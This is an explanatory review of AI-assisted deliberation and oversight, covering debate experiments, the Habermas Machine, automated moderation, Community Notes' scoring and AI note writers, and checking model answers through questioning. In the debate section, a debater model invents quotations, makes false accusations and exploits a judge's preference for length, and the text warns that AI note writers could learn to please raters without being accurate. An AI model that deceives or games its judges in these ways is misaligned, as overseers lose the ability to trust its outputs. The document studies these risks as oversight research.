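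Kenton and colleagues found the same with their ordinary judge, which did no better when Alice could reply to Bob. They then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Alice's rebuttal clearly helped this weaker judge, and the model's accuracy nearly matched what it reached with the ordinary judge and no rebuttal. Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the question, and Alice answered in capital letters. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the maths than when it heard only from Bob.

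Longer turns can do harm. In early runs without a word limit, Bob's criticisms kept getting longer, and he won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for length. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented this, and training went similarly under each. But such a limit also stops Bob from explaining a subtle mistake properly. Kenton and colleagues expect debaters to learn to fool the judge unless the rules restrain them.

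The theory and the experiments use turns for different things, so they don't really conflict. In the argument about primes, every turn cuts the dispute in half. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a similar example from programming. A critic says that one function in a large program returns the wrong value. The program's author defends the function by tracing its steps, and the critic objects to a single step, which uses a shared library. The author cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the program runs on a different version. The judge now has to check only a version number, whereas a rebuttal that just defended the whole solution again would not narrow the dispute.

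Most of the problems in these experiments were also small enough for a competent judge to check after one criticism. A real test of the theory would need problems too big for that, such as finding a mistake in 10,000 lines of code. The debaters would also have to narrow the dispute to a smaller part with each turn. Researchers could then vary the number of turns while keeping the total number of words the same.

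## AI help for people who deliberate

When people deliberate, AI can draft a statement for the group, moderate the discussion, or write corrections that people accept or reject. Trials of these uses have mostly measured whether people approve of the result, and few have checked whether it is true.

### Drafting common ground

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, writes statements that a divided group can endorse. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) report experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. Most worked in groups of five on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They never spoke to each other. Each question took about 15 minutes:

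1. Each person privately writes a short opinion, with reasons.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The program combines the predicted rankings as in an election and shows the group the leading drafts.
5. People rank these drafts, and each person writes a critique of the winner.
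6. The machine writes revised statements using the critiques, and the group ranks those too.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, reports that the simulated election raised people's endorsement of the statements the most. The election can find a compromise that few people would put first. Suppose two members would rank three drafts A, B, C, two would rank them C, B, A, and one would rank them B, A, C. Draft B is the first choice of only one member, but it wins because three of the five prefer it to A and three prefer it to C.

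In one trial, the researchers randomly chose one member of each of 75 groups to act as mediator, and gave them training and a bonus for popular statements. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer (an average of 126 words, compared with 105), but people still agreed with them more after adjusting for length. The mediators weren't professionals, so the machine might not beat an experienced mediator.

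People also preferred revised statements to first drafts. To check that they weren't just favouring something they had worked on, the researchers had 245 people write critiques and then hid those critiques from the machine for some of the statements. People gave higher rankings to the statements that used their critiques.

Groups were less divided after the process. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the difference between the shares of a group on each side, and it rose by about eight points, equivalent to a 70–30 split becoming 74–26. Agreement didn't change in a separate sample where people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, so mediation seems to matter more than seeing other opinions. The mediator may not need to be an AI, though, because opinions converged similarly when the human mediator's statement won.

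The machine's statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. Minorities made up 29% of divided groups on average, and in an analysis of the text, their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones.

The main objection is that a group can agree on something false. The machine can't check facts, as its developers acknowledge. If all five members wrongly believe that crime is rising, a statement that repeats the mistake will rank well. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) describes the machine as a tool for people who are already informed. The machine's largest realistic trial, an online citizens' assembly of 200 people, left out the expert evidence that such assemblies usually hear. Support there for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, but the trial couldn't show whether that was an improvement.

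In their follow-up, Tessler and colleagues suggest adding an AI assistant that answers factual questions, but warn that it could steer people towards a conclusion. They also expect that seeking the approval of very large groups could produce short, bland statements.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises another objection, from Volpe, who argues that Habermas never thought deliberation should be designed to produce consensus. A system that searches for the most acceptable wording may bypass the disagreement people needed to discuss.

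### Automated moderators

Stanford's online deliberation platform puts about ten people on a video call and automates most of the moderation. Its software runs a timed queue of speakers, prompts people who have been silent, and intervenes when someone is abusive. It also takes the group through the agenda but leaves some decisions to the members, who vote, for example, on whether they have covered the arguments for and against a proposal. At the end, the software helps them choose two questions for the experts.

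In September 2021, 962 Americans in 104 groups used the platform for a deliberative poll on climate and energy, while a control group of 661 only answered the questionnaires. Even without a human moderator, the participants' opinions changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions, mostly towards doing more about climate change. Majorities of Republicans came to support serious action on greenhouse gases.

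None of these groups had a human moderator, so the poll can't show whether software or a person moderates better. The platform's designers report that participants rate it at least as highly as participants in other projects rate human moderators, but those ratings came from different people at different events. A proper comparison would randomly assign groups within one event to software or a human moderator, then test what people had learned.

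Software may not make moderation much more neutral, since the opinions of trained human facilitators had almost no effect on participants in the Tanzanian deliberative poll. Its clearer advantage is that thousands of groups can meet without a human moderator for each one.

### How Community Notes chooses corrections

Community Notes lets users of the social network X add corrections to misleading posts. Volunteers propose notes, and other volunteers rate them as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. The programme began in January 2021 as Birdwatch. The data X had published by June 2025 covered about 1.9 million notes and 1.2 million raters, according to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025).

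Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) set out the core formula in *Birdwatch*. It predicts the rating that rater $u$ gives note $n$, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful:

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall tendency to rate notes as helpful, and the rater intercept $i_u$ is how much more generous this rater is than others. The viewpoint factors $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the rater and the note on a scale that the program infers from rating patterns alone. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) explains that, in practice, left-leaning raters have negative values and right-leaning raters have positive ones. The product $f_u f_n$ is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side. The note intercept $i_n$ is the helpfulness that remains after the formula accounts for generosity and viewpoint. X shows a note if $i_n$ is at least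 0.40, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026).

The program chooses values that predict the existing ratings well, but it penalises large values. According to *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026), the penalty is five times heavier for intercepts than for viewpoint factors (0.15 against 0.03). The program therefore attributes praise to shared viewpoints when it can.

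Suppose $\mu + i_u$ is 0.3 for every rater, and raters have a viewpoint of either 1 or −1.

| Who finds the note helpful | Share of all raters | Note intercept | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 90 right-leaning raters, none of 10 left-leaning raters | 90% | 0.20 | No |
| Three-quarters of each side | 75% | 0.45 | Yes |
| All 100 right-leaning raters, with no left-leaning raters | 100% | 0.12 | No |

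In the first row, the formula has to predict 1 for the right and 0 for the left. That requires $i_n + f_n = 0.7$ and $i_n - f_n = -0.3$, so $i_n$ is 0.2 and the viewpoint factor explains the rest. In the second row, both sides give the same average rating, so viewpoint explains nothing and the intercept is 0.75 − 0.3. (Both rows ignore the penalties, which matter little when a note has many ratings from both sides.)

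In the last row, the ratings determine only the sum, $i_n + f_n = 0.7$, and the split depends on the penalties. Minimising $0.15\,i_n^2 + 0.03\,f_n^2$ gives the intercept one-sixth of the total, or about 0.12, so even unanimous praise from one side isn't enough.

### Accuracy and conformity

A note can be wrong even if both sides like it, and some correct notes fail because they annoy one side. The direct evidence on accuracy is encouraging. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study of notes about Covid-19 and vaccines, which found 97% of them entirely accurate. But the study covers only one subject, and the figure doesn't measure how many accurate notes the system fails to display. In randomised surveys by Wojcik and colleagues at Twitter (now X), the notes the system chose made people less likely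 to agree with misleading claims.

The platform may have weakened its system by rewarding agreement. In September 2022, it began scoring raters on whether their ratings matched the final outcome, and newcomers needed a minimum score before they could write notes. In *Auditing the Auditors*, Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) find that raters on the minority side then moved towards the majority. Among 1,202 people who rated notes before and after the change, the correlation between their ratings and how well the notes matched their viewpoints fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

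The researchers think people were guessing which side would win. If so, some of the apparent agreement across viewpoints was only conformity. But the evidence is a before-and-after comparison, and Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in October 2022 could also have changed how people rated. Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose ratings are consistent, even if they consistently disagree with the majority.

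### The cost of delay

Ratings from both sides take time to collect, and a post keeps spreading meanwhile. Alimohammadi and colleagues cite a finding that a note attached within 12 hours cuts reposts by about 50%, while one attached after about 48 hours cuts them by less than 10%. Waiting for more ratings might improve the choice of notes, but it also makes them less effective at reducing reposts.

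Earlier notes also have an advantage over later notes on the same post. Li and Bakker ran an AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026 and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 notes that people wrote on the same posts. X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so people usually wrote first. The human notes had a median of 51 ratings, and the AI notes had a median of 22. The formula's penalty pulls every note's intercept towards zero, and it has a larger effect on notes with few ratings. X showed 18% of the human notes and 13% of the AI notes.

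When the researchers counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human notes, with an average intercept of 0.21 against 0.18. When people and the AI wrote at about the same time, there was no sign that the AI notes got fewer ratings.

### Notes written by AI

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that people and AI should both write notes but only people should rate them. X adopted this arrangement in September 2025 and labels AI-written notes for the volunteers who rate them.

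Li and Bakker found that politically neutral raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes on a scale from 0 to 1. The advantage was about the same among left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. Raters praised the AI notes more often than the human notes for neutral language and good sources. These judgments are opinions, and the study didn't independently check the facts in the notes.

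The largest AI writer belongs to the Community Notes team. Miller and colleagues, who work on that team, report that in June 2026 it wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of the notes X showed, but used only 22% of volunteers' ratings. When it and another writer both wrote about a post, its note came first 60% of the time, excluding deleted notes.

The team's program is fast partly because it acts on posts with fewer requests for a note. X gives AI writers several lists of posts. The typical post is ten hours old on the shortest list, which requires the most requests, and three hours old on the longest, where a far smaller share of posts need a note. The program predicts which of these are worth the effort, drafts several notes and discards those that raters would probably reject. After posting a note, it checks the ratings every minute and deletes the note if it seems likely to fail, sometimes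 after only three ratings. Deleting notes early saves volunteers' time, but it also lets the first few raters get a note removed before anyone else has judged it.

One of the writing models trains on notes that people previously found helpful. It could therefore learn to please raters without being right, like a debater that learns to exploit a judge. Miller and colleagues measure approval, speed and views, but not accuracy.

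Of the posts on which X showed a note, 42% had no note written by a person. The team takes this as a sign that volunteers were satisfied with the AI's version, but some volunteers may have had no time to write a note or may never have seen the post.

### Checking one model's answer

Volunteers can check a short note by opening its source. A long plan or calculation is harder to verify, and asking the model to explain it may not help, since people who questioned an AI consultant couldn't tell whether it was honest. Zhang and colleagues work out when questioning a model does justify accepting its answer. In their example, a conference organiser checks a schedule one requirement at a time.

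The schedule example assumed that the organiser makes no mistakes. Suppose instead that the person carries out each check correctly with probability $c$, and that a correct check exposes a false claim with probability $d$. The chance that a false claim passes $n$ checks is then at most

$$(1 - cd)^n$$

This limit holds however cleverly the model replies, as long as $c$ and $d$ are correct. Questions that only ask for clarification can suggest what to check next, but they don't count as evidence.

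The number of checks needed can be impractical. For a schedule with 100 requirements, a random check finds a single clash with probability 0.01. If the organiser does 90% of checks correctly, it takes 332 checks to bring the risk of missing the clash below 5%. The organiser could make a mistake in any of them, so the theory gives practically no assurance that a schedule without clashes would be accepted.

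Some tasks have much better checks. To verify a product of two large tables of numbers, a person can multiply each side by a random column of zeros and ones and compare the results. This exposes a wrong product at least half the time. In an example with assumed rates of human error, five such checks accept a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time, compared with 6.2% for redoing the whole multiplication, because the longer calculation gives the person more chances to make mistakes. However, the checks are guaranteed to accept a correct product only 91.1% of the time, compared with 93.8% for redoing the multiplication.

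Verification through dialogue therefore requires a claim that is definitely true or false, checks with a known chance of catching errors, and a person who can do enough of them reliably. Zhang and colleagues haven't tested this on people. They report simulations in which Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 without using the prescribed checks. On graduate-level science questions, Haiku accepted 67% of Sonnet's correct first answers unchanged, and 15% of its wrong ones. On a harder exam, it accepted 25% of the correct ones and 32% of the wrong ones, so its approval was no longer a useful sign of accuracy.

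### Do people still think for themselves?

People using the Habermas Machine first write their own opinions, and the experiment with hidden critiques shows that what they write changes the outcome. But in two-thirds of rounds, participants said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. They may have learned from the others, or just found the machine's wording convenient. Tessler and colleagues found no significant sign that slanted statements pulled opinions towards one side. They didn't test whether people could explain their new views without the statement in front of them.

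Experiments on other tasks show that people can rely on AI help instead of checking for themselves. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which explanations from a language model made people faster at fact-checking but also led them to accept convincing wrong answers. They also cite a 2021 study in which "cognitive forcing", such as asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer, reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. For a similar reason, Delphi panels start by asking experts for private estimates.

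*Habermolt* (2026) instead has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. It argues that people's attention limits how much they can take part, even with an AI mediator, because they still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. But people often can't say in advance what they will think after a discussion. In New Haven, average opinion on tax sharing moved from opposition to support in one morning among those who discussed it first. An AI representative working from their earlier opinions would have had to predict that change.
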